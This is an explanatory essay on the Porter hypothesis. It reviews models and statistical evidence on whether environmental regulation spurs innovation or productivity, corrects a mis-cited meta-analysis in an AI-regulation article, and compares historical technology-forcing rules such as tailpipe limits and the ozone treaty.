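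Porter and van der Linde also pointed out that industry often exaggerates costs in advance. Paper companies predicted that one set of rules would cost $16.40 a ton, but the actual cost was $4.00 to $5.50. The economist Richard Morgenstern reported in *The Environmental Forum* that regulators' own forecasts were too high for 12 of 25 rules and too low for six. Often the forecast was too high because the rule had reduced pollution by less than expected, so the lower cost was not a sign of success. Even when a rule costs less than predicted, it still adds to companies' costs.

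### A rule that costs 100 and saves 30

Much of this argument was about how large the offsets are. Suppose that complying with a rule costs a company 100, and that the company develops a new process that saves 30:

net cost = cost of complying − savings from innovation = 100 − 30 = 70

The weak version of the hypothesis is true here because the rule led to innovation. The strong version is false because the company is still 70 worse off, and the savings would have to exceed 100 for it to be true. Testing the narrow version requires comparing this rule with another. It would be true if, for example, a rule that required a particular device had led to savings of only 10.

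The Environmental Law Institute describes one such estimate, from actual factories, in which greater efficiency offset 18 cents of each dollar of cost, leaving a net cost of 82 cents.

Porter and van der Linde wrote that innovation may "partially or more than fully offset" the costs of regulation. Few economists objected to the claim of a partial offset. In *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2013) trace the idea that regulation can spur innovation to the economist John Hicks in 1932, and say it would not have caused a controversy by itself.

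### Models in which a rule raises profits

Since 1991, economists have built models in which the strong version can be true. These models all have to include a failure inside the company or in its market, because a company that always made the best choice in a market with no other failures could not profit from having fewer choices.

Some models assume that managers put things off. In a 2006 model by Ambec and Barla, a manager gives too much weight to the present. Suppose a project costs 10 in the year it starts and brings in 14 the year after, and the manager values anything in the future at 60 percent of its worth. Starting now seems to be worth 0.6 × 14 − 10 = −1.6. Starting next year seems to be worth 0.6 × (14 − 10) = 2.4, so the manager waits, and will make the same choice next year. A fine of 5 for missing this year's deadline reduces the value of waiting to −2.6, which is worse than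 −1.6, so the manager starts now and the company gains the 4 it would otherwise have kept postponing.

This requires a management failure that the owners can't fix by changing the manager's pay or hiring somebody else. In similar models, the manager avoids risk or exaggerates the cost of new technology to get a bigger budget. But a rule may not solve the problem. Wagner describes a 2003 model by Campbell in which a manager with lopsided rewards may keep postponing the investment even after the rule takes effect.

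Resources for the Future objected that competitors or a takeover should eventually get rid of wasteful managers, unless the waste is hard for outsiders to see, in which case regulators won't see it either. But if a deadline makes managers look for savings, regulators need only some reason to think the savings exist, even if they don't know where.

Other models depend on knowledge spilling over to rivals. Suppose research costs a company 10 and is worth 8 to that company and 8 to a competitor that copies it. A company that does the research alone loses 2, so neither company does it. If a rule makes both do it, each gains 8 + 8 − 10 = 6. The managers are being sensible, but the market fails because inventors can't charge for everything that others learn from them. In a 2002 model by Mohr, the knowledge comes from using a new technology, so each company would rather let the others go first.

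Spillovers alone are not enough for the strong version to hold. In Mohr's model, the unused technology must also be more productive than the old one once companies have learned to use it. Utilities learned to run scrubbers more cheaply, but a plant with a scrubber still cost more to run than the same plant without one. If the problem is that companies do too little research, a government could subsidise research directly.

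In a third group of models, companies gain from regulation because it changes what their rivals do. André and colleagues (2009), as summarised by Ambec and colleagues, assume that companies sell products of different environmental quality in a market with limited competition. No company wants to be the first to improve its product, but all of them can earn more if a minimum standard makes everyone do so. In a 1996 model by Simpson and Bradford, the rival is a foreign company. A strict rule commits the domestic company to research that will lower its costs, and the foreign company responds by producing less.

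Both models assume market power, since companies in a fully competitive market can't influence prices or force rivals to cut back. Simpson and Bradford's model also assumes that the domestic company could not have committed convincingly without the rule. Wagner reports that the domestic company gains an advantage only rarely. Resources for the Future notes that the result follows only if companies compete over how much they produce rather than on price.

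Higher profits in these models can also come at someone else's expense. In a 2008 model by Mohr and Saha, a rule makes an industry produce less, so prices rise and the companies earn more without inventing anything. DuPont's interest in a CFC ban is a milder example, since part of its extra profit would come from customers who had been happy with a cheaper product.

### Which version answers which claim

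The weak version is enough to answer the ossification claim, because that claim is about methods, not money. The company in the example has adopted a new process, even though it is 70 worse off. But the weak version has to hold for more than one round, because a company might redesign its process to meet a limit and then stop, as Porter and van der Linde feared.

Evidence for the strong version can be less useful here because Porter and van der Linde define innovation broadly enough to include changes in how a company markets or supports a product. The Green Lights projects also mostly involved equipment already on sale. A rule requiring every company to install efficient lighting might save them all money without producing any new technology.

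The claim that regulation costs nothing is true only if the strong version holds across all the companies a rule affects, including those that found no savings, and after counting any higher prices that customers pay. The summary of a 1992 EPA conference came close to making this claim when it said that complying could save companies money and improve the competitiveness of the American economy. The examples from Dow and Robbins can't support a claim that broad.

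A rule can be worthwhile even if the strong version of the hypothesis is false. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* concludes that environmental rules raise production costs and lower productivity, but that their benefits to society appear to be much larger than the costs. Smaller offsets matter most when a rule's costs and benefits are close. If the cleaner air from the rule in the example is worth 80, offsets that cut the rule's cost from 100 to 70 make it worthwhile.

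## What do the statistical tests of the Porter hypothesis show?

Porter's supporters cited a handful of companies like Dow, and the critics cited national totals, but neither could show how regulation affects a typical firm. Since the 1990s, economists have studied this using data on thousands of firms, plants and industries. Most of the evidence suggests that regulation leads firms to do more research on the problem it covers. Economists agree much less about whether flexible rules are better at prompting this research, and there is only limited evidence that the innovation pays for itself.

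### Measuring rules and innovation

Economists can't directly observe how strict a regulation is, so many American studies use the amount firms spent on compliance as a substitute. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, used this measure but warned that a firm may spend a lot because it responded badly rather than because the rule was strict. A very severe rule could also reduce total spending by closing the plants that would have spent the most.

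International studies often measure how strict each country's environmental policies are with an index from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD acknowledges in *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* that the index ignores enforcement, so a country with strict laws and no inspectors would score well.

Innovation is also hard to measure. Research spending measures firms' effort but not their success. Patents measure results more directly, but firms don't patent all their inventions, and official statistics sort patents by technology, not by the industry that produced them. For example, a General Motors patent on a digital controller for fuel injectors would probably count toward the electronics industry.

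Regulated firms also differ from unregulated ones in ways unrelated to regulation. Steelmakers spend a lot on pollution control and relatively little on research, while electronics companies do the opposite. Comparing the two would make regulation appear to reduce research even if it had no effect. Causation can also run from the economy to regulation. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, point out that productive economies may find it easier to adopt strict policies, while countries with large polluting industries may face more resistance to them.

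### More research, but not more patents

Jaffe and Palmer wrote the first well-known test, and also divided the hypothesis into its weak, narrow and strong versions. Karen Palmer had co-written the economists' 1995 reply to Porter, but this study was more cautious than either side of that debate. It covered American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991 and estimated, in simplified form:

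log(research spending) = b × log(compliance spending in the previous year) + industry effect + year effect + other controls

The industry effect removes permanent differences between industries, such as steel and electronics, so b reflects what happened when the same industry's compliance spending rose or fell. Including the industry effect changed b from about −0.12, which would mean that regulation discourages research, to about +0.15. At that rate, an industry whose compliance spending doubled would spend about 11 percent more on research the following year.

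Jaffe and Palmer also estimated b separately for 24 industries, using both the previous year's spending and a five-year average, and the results varied widely. In eight industries, including drugs and electronic components, the effect was clearly positive on both measures. In fabricated metals it was clearly negative on both, and in several others the sign depended on the measure.

They found no effect on patents, even in industries where new processes made up more than 40 percent of patents, which is where Porter's argument should apply best. The extra research may have produced little. Or equipment suppliers may have made the inventions, as they often did with catalytic converters, in which case the patents might not appear under the regulated industry.

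Jaffe and Palmer also counted patents of every kind, so a modest rise in pollution-control patents could have been too small to notice in the total. An earlier study by Lanjouw and Mody counted only environmental patents and found that they rose one to two years after compliance costs did. The research on car patents described earlier also focused on relevant technologies, and found that invention rose as regulation became stricter in at least some periods.

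### The European carbon market

The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, allowed a better test. It covers more than 12,000 power stations and industrial plants, but only those above a certain size, so two similar companies could face different rules because only one had a boiler just large enough to be covered.

Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used this to look for the system's effect on patents. They identified 5,568 regulated firms and found suitable comparisons for 3,428 of them. Each comparison firm was in the same country and narrow industry as its regulated match, and was similar in age, sales and earlier patenting. They compared how much each group's patenting changed between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009.

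The matched firms filed 316 patents on low-carbon technology in the second period. Calel and Dechezleprêtre estimate that the firms would have filed 232 without the carbon market, so the market led to 84 more, an increase of 36 percent. The plausible range is 20 to 69 percent. Applying the same estimate to all the regulated firms gives 183 extra patents, an increase of 9 percent.

The 9 percent figure is less secure than the 36 percent one because it assumes that the unmatched firms responded in the same way as the matched ones. The figures imply that the unmatched firms filed more than four-fifths of the low-carbon patents. Large companies that do a lot of research are the hardest to match, because few unregulated firms are like them.

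Even if the estimate is right, the effect on technology as a whole was tiny. The extra patents added less than 1 percent to low-carbon filings at the European Patent Office and accounted for about 2 percent of the rise after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also looked at 12,000 firms that were likely to supply technology to the regulated companies or buy it from them, and found no convincing effect in either direction.

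This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the weak version, because the comparison firms are so similar. But permits cost only about €10 a ton on average in those years and were close to zero much of the time. Power companies could cut emissions by running gas plants more and coal plants less. The carbon market was not technology-forcing, so the study shows that firms responded to mild pressure, but not how they would respond to a requirement they could not yet meet.

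### Does green research displace other research?

A firm with 100 researchers might respond to a rule by moving ten of them from product development to pollution control. It would then produce more green patents without doing more research overall. The economist Richard Schmalensee raised this objection in 1994, suggesting that the abandoned projects might have been more profitable. Jaffe and Palmer found a rise in research spending but could not rule out that it was only "an expensive diversion" from the firms' other work.

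Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that the European carbon market did not displace patenting on other technologies, which rose by about 1.9 percent at the matched firms. Rozendaal and Vollebergh likewise saw no fall in combustion engine patents when fuel economy standards tightened. But Mansouri and Tounsi cite a 2012 study by Kneller and Manderson which suggests that environmental research may crowd out conventional research.

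The European result is reassuring, but patent counts weight every patent equally, so a firm could give up a valuable project for a minor one without changing the total. Comparing firms can also miss displacement between them. Jaffe and Palmer note that the supply of researchers is more or less fixed in the short run, so if regulated firms hire more, other employers have fewer. Permits were also cheap, so companies had little reason to abandon other projects. A strict rule with a short deadline could well displace more.

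Displacing other research would not support the ossification claim, since a firm that moves its engineers onto a new problem is hardly stuck with its old technique. But it would make the rule more expensive than the compliance figures suggest, because those figures leave out the value of the abandoned research.

### Taxes, permits and standards

Economists usually test the narrow version by comparing market-based policies, such as taxes and permits, with standards and limits. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, counts only five earlier studies of this kind. Lanoie and colleagues (2011) used a survey that asked managers which policies mattered to them and whether they had a budget for environmental research. The other four compared countries' green patents with the OECD index (Fabrizi and colleagues, 2018; Hassan and Rousselière, 2022; Zhang,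 Zheng and colleagues, 2022; Prokop and colleagues, 2023).

| Study | Effect of market-based policy | Effect of standards and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lanoie and colleagues | None detected for taxes | Positive for performance standards, none detected for technology standards |
| Fabrizi and colleagues | Positive | Mostly none detected |
| Hassan and Rousselière | None detected | Positive |
| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues | None detected | Positive |
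| Prokop and colleagues | Negative | Positive |

Four of the five therefore found that some kind of standard was more closely tied to green innovation than market-based policy was, though most economists would expect the opposite.

Herzer thinks the problem lies partly in the index. The 2014 version, which all four patent studies used, counted guaranteed prices for renewable electricity as a market-based policy and government research grants as a non-market one. A country that gave generous grants would appear to have strict standards, and any patents that came from the grants would make standards look effective. The patent totals also included inventions from public laboratories, which have no emissions costs to reduce.

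Herzer's own test used a revised index that puts subsidies and grants in a separate category, and measured private firms' spending on environmental research. A one-point rise in the score for market-based policy, which runs from 0 to 6, was associated with about 38 percent more spending. The estimate for standards was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero.

These are improvements, but Herzer's sample is small, with 176 observations from 14 countries between 1990 and 2015. Half of the countries had fewer than ten consecutive years of data, and the sample omits the United States, Japan and Germany, where companies do much of the world's environmental research. In a larger study of 48 countries, Mansouri and Tounsi found that higher environmental taxes were associated with fewer patents overall but more research spending in developed countries. However, they describe that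 spending as public, so it is weak evidence of how firms respond.

A more basic problem for the ossification debate is that the OECD index groups performance standards, which set a limit but leave the method open, with technology standards, which require a particular device. Porter and van der Linde thought performance standards were much better. Only Lanoie and colleagues separated the two, and they found that performance standards made environmental research more likely while technology standards had no clear effect. This fits Porter's argument well, but it is based on managers' impressions and on whether a firm had a research budget, not how large the budget was.

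Herzer's explanation for why standards should do little also depends on how demanding the standards are. Firms can meet an ordinary standard by buying existing equipment, and then have no reason to go further. They can't do this if no equipment on sale meets the standard. None of these studies separates technology-forcing standards from other standards, so they can't show whether technology-forcing standards work better or worse than a tax.

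### Productivity in American factories

Most tests of the strong version look at total factor productivity, which is the amount a plant produces from a given quantity of labour, equipment and materials:

productivity = output ÷ combined inputs

*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) estimates the effect of air pollution rules using nearly 1.2 million observations of American plants from 1972 to 1993. Under the Clean Air Act, the government classified each county every year as meeting or missing the national standard for each of four pollutants. Plants that emitted a pollutant faced stricter rules if their county had missed the standard for it. Greenstone and colleagues could compare the same plant in years with and without the stricter rules, while allowing for changes that affected all plants in its county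 or industry.

Productivity fell by about 2.6 percent at polluting plants that stayed open. Greenstone and colleagues think the true loss was larger. They had to measure output by revenue, so higher prices could mask part of a fall in production. The plants that suffered most had also probably closed and dropped out of the data. Correcting for both problems raised the estimate to 4.8 percent, or about $21 billion a year, which is 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits.

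Ozone rules reduced productivity the most, but productivity appeared to rise under carbon monoxide rules, especially at oil refineries. Mansouri and Tounsi mention an earlier study by Berman and Bui that also found productivity gains at refineries in California. Savings of the kind Porter described may therefore be fairly common in one industry and rare in others.

This is strong evidence against the claim that regulation usually pays for itself, but it is not evidence that regulation stops innovation. Productivity measures do not count cleaner air as output. Suppose a plant makes 100 units of output from 100 units of input, and a new rule requires equipment that adds 3 units of input. The plant's measured productivity falls from 1 to 100 ÷ 103, or about 0.97, even if the equipment is a major innovation.

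Greenstone and colleagues also say that the rules of this period mostly required plants to install specific equipment. Porter and van der Linde had criticised this kind of regulation, so they could reply that the result confirms their view.

### Gains in China and Europe

A study of China is more favourable to the hypothesis. In 1998 the government required firms in about half of the country's prefectures to control sulphur dioxide or adopt cleaner technology. Lu and Pless (2025), in *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, compared firms in regulated and unregulated prefectures from 1996 to 2006. Regulated firms' productivity rose by about 5 percent relative to unregulated firms in less polluting industries, but did not change in dirtier ones.

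Part of the gain came from weaker firms closing. If three firms have productivity of 90, 100 and 110 and the weakest closes, the average rises from 100 to 105, although neither remaining firm has improved. The economy may still benefit, because workers and capital can move to more productive firms, but this isn't the mechanism Porter had in mind.

Lu and Pless also found that surviving firms had newer machinery and used fewer materials for the same output, which is closer to Porter's idea. These firms adopted better equipment but did not necessarily invent it. The changes appeared mainly at private firms, perhaps because the government protected state-owned ones.

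The gains appeared where the rule required least, which is a little suspicious. This makes sense if every regulated firm found some savings but only the dirty ones had large costs that offset them. But the government chose the regulated areas for their pollution, so they tended to be more industrial. China's economy was also changing very quickly, so other economic changes could explain some of the gains. Lu and Pless allowed for different trends in different prefectures, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

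Two European results are similarly mixed. *Causal Impact* appears to support the strong version for German manufacturers in the carbon market, but only briefly.

*Causal Impact Of European Union Emission Trading Scheme On Firm Behaviour* (2021) found a significant gain in performance only in the market's first year, and the gain was clear in the paper industry. New technology usually takes longer than a year to develop, so these firms were more likely making better use of the technology they already had. Rubashkina and colleagues (2015), whom Mansouri and Tounsi cite, found that regulation raised patenting in European manufacturing but had no significant effect on productivity, as we would expect if the weak version of the hypothesis is true and the strong version is false.

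### Winners, losers and averages

A 2017 study by Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer, summarised by the OECD, helps explain why researchers reach such different answers. It covered industries in 17 countries and firms in 11. When environmental policy tightened, productivity growth rose temporarily in the most advanced industries and fell in none. Among firms, though, only the most productive fifth gained, and the least productive half lost.

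Both results can be true if the weakest firms close, because that raises the industry's average even if most of the remaining firms are worse off. Albrizio and colleagues found only indirect evidence of such closures, from the ages of surviving firms. They also found that market-based policies were better for productivity than standards, which supports the narrow version of the hypothesis more clearly than the patent studies do.

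The answer can depend on whether a study examines firms or industries. The results for firms are the relevant ones for a company that wants to know whether a rule will help it, and they are not encouraging unless the company is already among the best in its industry.

### Two meta-analyses

The meta-analysis *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications of how regulation affects productivity or competitiveness. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries.

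Cohen and Tubb consider this pattern consistent with the strong version, because innovation might take time to spread through an economy. The pattern could also arise because weak firms close or because productive countries choose stricter rules. An insignificant estimate doesn't prove that regulation has no effect, since a small sample or a poor measure of stringency can also produce one.

In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) pooled 58 papers on green innovation and found that regulation generally increased it, though the results varied by type of country and level of analysis. They say this confirms the hypothesis overall, but the finding mainly supports the weak version.

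They write that the results validate the narrow version, yet they also report that command-and-control regulation, the traditional kind that dictates what firms must do, had the most consistent and effective link with green innovation. This is the opposite of what Porter's argument would predict. The finding does fit the four studies in the table that favoured standards, though it may have the same measurement problems.

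Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, tallied the conclusions of 84 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2022. Researchers confirmed the weak version most often, and rejected the strong and narrow versions much more often than the weak one. Counting papers gives a poor study the same weight as a good one, and there was no standard way of measuring regulation, innovation or productivity. Still, the tally matches the two meta-analyses in showing a stronger case for increased innovation than for higher profits.

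### A mistaken citation in the AI debate

These results have started to appear in arguments about AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that a country does not have to give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. Abiri considers environmental regulation perhaps the strongest evidence that rules and innovation are compatible. The article, citing Cohen and Tubb, states that a meta-analysis of 58 international studies confirms that environmental regulations "consistently drive innovation rather than suppress it".

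Cohen and Tubb reviewed 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness, but Abiri describes their study as covering 58 publications on innovation. Both details match Zhang and colleagues, so Abiri probably confused the two papers. Cohen and Tubb's most likely result was no significant effect, but Abiri writes in a footnote that they found strict but flexible regulation "typically raises productivity".

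| Claim in Abiri's article | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| A meta-analysis of 58 studies shows that regulation consistently drives innovation | Zhang and colleagues found a generally positive effect on green innovation, with variation between countries |
| Cohen and Tubb found that strict, flexible regulation typically raises productivity | They most often found no significant effect |
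| The Porter hypothesis shows that innovation more than offsets compliance costs | This is the strong version, which researchers have rejected much more often than the weak one |

Abiri did not need to claim so much to dispute the belief that safety rules would slow AI development to a crippling degree. If most studies can't detect an effect on productivity, that is a fair reason to doubt that regulation is usually crippling. A manufacturing industry can survive even the 4.8 percent loss that Greenstone and colleagues estimated.

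Even with the citation corrected, Zhang and colleagues' result is about green innovation, which means better ways of reducing pollution. The closest equivalent in AI is better ways of making models safe, so the result is a reason to expect that safety rules would lead to more safety research. Whether those rules would slow the development of more capable models is a separate question, and the studies of productivity and displaced research are more relevant to it. Their results are less favourable to Abiri's argument, and they come from factories and power plants, where a delay of a few months usually matters much less than it does to a company competing to release the next model.

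## What separates rules that drove innovation from rules that held it back?

After decades of modeling, economists have no general answer to whether taxes, permits or standards produce the most innovation. The case histories suggest that the type of rule often matters less than whether firms expect the government to enforce it even if most of them fail to comply.

### Taxes, permits and standards

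The usual argument for a pollution tax is that, unlike a limit, it rewards a firm for every extra tonne it removes. Suppose a factory can remove its first 40 tonnes of pollution for $40 each and the next 20 for $70 each. It will remove 40 tonnes under either a limit that requires this or a tax of $60 a tonne. A new device then cuts the cost of removing each tonne by $15. Under the limit, the factory saves 40 × $15 = $600. Under the tax, it also removes the next 20 tonnes for $55 each instead of paying the $60 tax, and so saves another $100.

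Magat (1979), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on Innovation*, objected that the two policies are then no longer equivalent, because the tax reduces pollution more. If the regulator lowered the tax to $50 to keep pollution at the limit, the device would save $600 under either policy. Magat derived a more general version of this result, assuming that no firm expects its own inventions to change the tax.

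Magat was much more critical of limits that regulators base on a particular device. Firms may legally use another method, but regulators are less likely to fine a firm for missing the limit if it installed the recommended device. A firm that invents something better may also have to fit it in all its plants sooner than it would like. Magat expected such rules to spread techniques faster but reduce the number of new ones. This part of the argument is informal, but it describes fairly precisely how a rule could lock in a technique.

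In 1989, Milliman and Prince ranked policy instruments by how much they encourage firms to adopt cleaner technology, with auctioned permits first, then taxes and subsidies, then free permits and standards. *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, Requate's 2005 survey of this research, criticizes the ranking because it is based on what the whole industry would save if every firm adopted the technology, while each firm decides based on its own saving. As firms adopt the technology, they need fewer permits and the price falls, so the remaining firms can buy cheap permits instead. After correcting for this, Requate and a co-author found that taxes give the strongest incentive if the government leaves its policy unchanged. They also found that auctioned and free permits give the same incentive, which is sometimes weaker than that of a standard.

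Even this ranking doesn't hold when a few large firms compete. Under a standard, a firm that lowers its costs can take sales from its rivals. Under permits, its research also lowers the permit price, which helps those rivals. Montero's *Permits, Standards, and Innovation* (2002) shows that standards can therefore encourage more research than permits. Fischer, Parry and Pizer compared taxes, auctioned permits and free permits in *Instrument Choice for Environmental Protection When Technological Innovation is Endogenous*, and found that each could do much better than the other two in some circumstances.

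The legal scholar David Driesen, whose objections Taylor and colleagues summarise, thinks the contrast between economic incentives and "command-and-control" rules is false. A firm under an ordinary limit also gains by finding a cheaper way to comply, as the factory's $600 shows. Trading rewards some firms for cutting more than they must, but it lets others buy permits instead of innovating. Driesen also doubts that trading keeps up the pressure for longer than traditional rules do. A fixed cap gets harder to meet as the economy grows, but so does a traditional rule that forbids any increase in emissions.

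Theory can't give a single ranking of the instruments because the ranking depends on how many firms compete, how easily they copy each other and how the government responds to what they invent. Most of these models also assume that firms can already cut pollution at some price, if only by producing less. Under a technology-forcing rule, firms may have no way to comply except to stop selling, so the government may have to choose between closing an industry and relaxing the rule.

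### What happens if every firm fails?

If no firm can meet the deadline, the government will probably relent, and firms know this when they decide how much research to do. Suppose that research costs a firm 100 and has a 60 percent chance of success. A firm that can't comply loses 400 if the government enforces the rule, and compliance itself is free once the research has succeeded. Research is worthwhile if

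0.6 × 400 × probability of enforcement > 100

which requires a probability above about 42 percent. If complying also cost 100, the probability would have to be above 56 percent.

A harsher penalty doesn't necessarily help, because the government may be less willing to impose it. A 40 percent chance of losing 400 makes the research worth 0.6 × 0.4 × 400 = 96, which is slightly too little to justify doing it. A 90 percent chance of losing 200 makes it worth 108, so the milder threat works better.

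The probability that the government will enforce the rule also depends on whether other firms can comply. Suppose there are two firms, and the probability is 90 percent if at least one can comply and 20 percent if neither can. The table shows one firm's expected cost, including research.

| | Rival does no research | Rival does research |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does no research | 80 | 248 |
| Firm does research | 132 | 199 |

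If the rival does nothing, the firm should do nothing too, because 80 is less than 132. If the rival does research, the firm should too, because the rival's possible success makes enforcement much more likely. Either outcome is stable, but both firms are better off if neither does research, so they have a strong reason to reach an understanding, and neither would gain by breaking it.

Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modelled an industry whose government can't commit to a standard and doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. As a result, firms that decide jointly do too little research.

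### Why firms break ranks

The example leaves out what a firm could gain by being the only one able to comply. Suppose this would bring in 150 in extra sales if the government enforces the rule. Doing research alone then has an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.9 × 150 = 81, which reduces the cost of that choice from 132 to 51. Since 51 is less than 80, the firm should do the research even if its rival does nothing.

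Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modeled a government that announces a standard, lets firms do research, and then revises the standard to suit what they have achieved. In the model, a monopolist does no research, because success would only bring a stricter rule. Society gets 83 percent of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 98 percent if the government can commit to its original standard. With two competing firms, society gets 99 percent even without commitment, because a firm that did no research would risk its rival using an invention to raise its costs.

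These percentages depend on the numbers and equations Puller chose, and Puller doesn't claim they apply generally. The result also holds only if firms can keep the benefits of their inventions. Both firms stop doing research when at least 80 percent of one firm's new technology passes to the other.

Some companies have behaved as the model predicts. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules, to the annoyance of its competitor Maytag. In 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulators that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, but didn't mention that it had applied for a patent. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. Ng's *Deriving Competitive Advantage from Environmental Regulations*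 notes that regulators use evidence from existing and developing technologies to set later standards. This gives companies a reason to innovate, but it also lets the first company to do so steer the rule towards its own product.

Independent suppliers have an even clearer reason to prove that a limit is feasible, because they gain from enforcement and have no factories that the government might close. Engelhard's 1972 testimony that its catalytic converter worked made enforcement more likely for every carmaker. But suppliers also suffer if the government hesitates. Magat describes two companies, Dana and Echlin, that developed devices to reduce nitrogen oxides from older cars after California gained the power to require them in 1971. The state approved the devices but had not started the programme by 1974. Dana claimed to have lost $9 million, and Echlin $4.7 million.

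Governments can also try to make their threats more believable. Requate describes a model by Gersbach and Glazer in which tradable permits do this, because a firm that has not invested can buy permits and the government doesn't have to shut it down. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* proposes threatening to regulate with some probability. Firms may take this more seriously than a threat to regulate for certain, if carrying out the latter would be too costly to be believable. In a similar scheme by Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, the probability of regulation falls as firms reach agreed stages of development. This rewards progress, but officials would find it awkward to tell the public that they had left a safety rule partly to chance.

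### The 1969 case against the carmakers

In January 1969 the U.S. Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. According to the U.S. District Court's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), it charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on such equipment from others. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the department accused them of "hindering and delaying" these devices as far back as 1953. The federal government had encouraged the companies to work together on pollution.

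The carmakers had agreed in 1955 to license their pollution-control patents to each other. Sharing inventions can spread a good device quickly, but it also removes most of the advantage of being first. In the two-firm example, the 150 in extra sales would disappear, and doing nothing would again be the safer choice.

No court decided whether the accusation was true. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months and brought no criminal charges, and the companies settled without admitting liability. Most of the alleged conduct came before the first federal emission limits, so it would have been an attempt to keep regulators from learning what was possible rather than a response to a technology-forcing rule. But the accusation fits the carmakers' sudden change of mind in California in 1964, after the state certified outside suppliers' devices.

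The settlement barred automakers from sharing confidential emission technology and from agreeing to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The judge approved it in October 1969, fourteen months before Congress passed the Clean Air Act. The settlement may have helped the Act work, since General Motors later broke with Ford and Chrysler over converters. The U.S. District Court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) still banned agreements to delay installing devices but explicitly allowed lawful joint research. That distinction seems sensible, because companies can pool their research without agreeing on when to use it.

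### Comparing the cases

The table compares nine rules on six features that might explain their results. A deadline counts as credible if firms had good reason to expect the government to hold them roughly to it. A rule counts as open to revision if somebody could change its requirements without passing a new law.

| Rule | Measurable result | Shown in the laboratory | Independent suppliers | Credible deadline | Way to grant delay | Way to revise the rule | New technique in wide use |
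|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailpipe limits, 1970 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | From 1975 |
| Scrubber rules, 1971 and 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | At new plants |
| Ozone treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | By the mid-1990s |
| Fuel economy standards, 1975 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Gradually |
| Zero-emission mandate, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Around 2021 |
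| Airbag rule, 1970 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | In the 1990s |
| Truck brake rule, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | After 1995 |
| Cellulosic fuel quotas, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Personalised handgun law, 2002 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Some rules are marked "partly" because companies could get around them. Carmakers could pay a small penalty for missing a fuel economy standard, and utilities could avoid the scrubber rules by keeping old plants running.

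The first two columns hardly vary, so they can't explain why some rules worked and others didn't. The conditions they list may still be necessary, since a government is unlikely to demand a result that it can't measure or that nobody has come close to achieving. But a laboratory demonstration is weak evidence that a technique is ready for use. Electric cars worked as prototypes in 1990 but cost too much, and antilock brakes failed once truckers relied on them. Existing strengths may matter too. *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, found that strict rules helped European firms in chemicals and green technology, where they already had an advantage, but that digital rules often produced no globally competitive firms.

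Independent suppliers helped with catalytic converters and scrubbers, but the ozone treaty succeeded without them because DuPont and other CFC producers expected to sell the substitutes themselves. Suppliers may not need to be independent, as long as someone who can do the research will profit from enforcement. But cellulosic fuel failed even though its producers had a strong incentive to succeed.

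The credible deadline fits the results best. Firms had reason to take the scrubber rules, the ozone treaty and, to some extent, the tailpipe limits seriously. They had less reason to believe in the airbag rule or the zero-emission mandate, since the agencies that wrote those rules could also weaken them. The clear exception is the truck brake rule, which shows that a firm deadline can make things worse if the technology is not ready.

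Provisions for delaying or revising a rule were at least as common among the failures as among the successes. The important difference is how officials use them. When EPA granted a suspension in 1973, it set interim limits that most carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet, and members of the ozone treaty used revisions to speed up the cuts. California's regulators, by contrast, suspended their early quotas altogether. Some uncertainty may even be useful. A 1985 review of ten regulations by Ashford, Ayers and Stone, cited by Taylor and colleagues, concluded that too much uncertainty can stop innovation but too little "will stimulate only minimum compliance technology".

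The handgun law is the only one of the nine that clearly helped keep a new product off the market, because the product's first sale would trigger the mandate.

### What nine cases can prove

Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, so nine cases can't separate the effect of one feature from the effects of the others. Five of the nine are also rules for vehicle makers in the United States. The marks depend on judgement, and hindsight makes them less reliable. It is easy to call a deadline credible after the government has kept it, so the column that fits best may partly be based on the result.

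Hart lists twelve conditions that make innovation more likely. Several are not in the table, such as moderate competition, spare money for research, and an expectation that the rule will get stricter. Hart warns that no condition or combination of conditions guarantees success.

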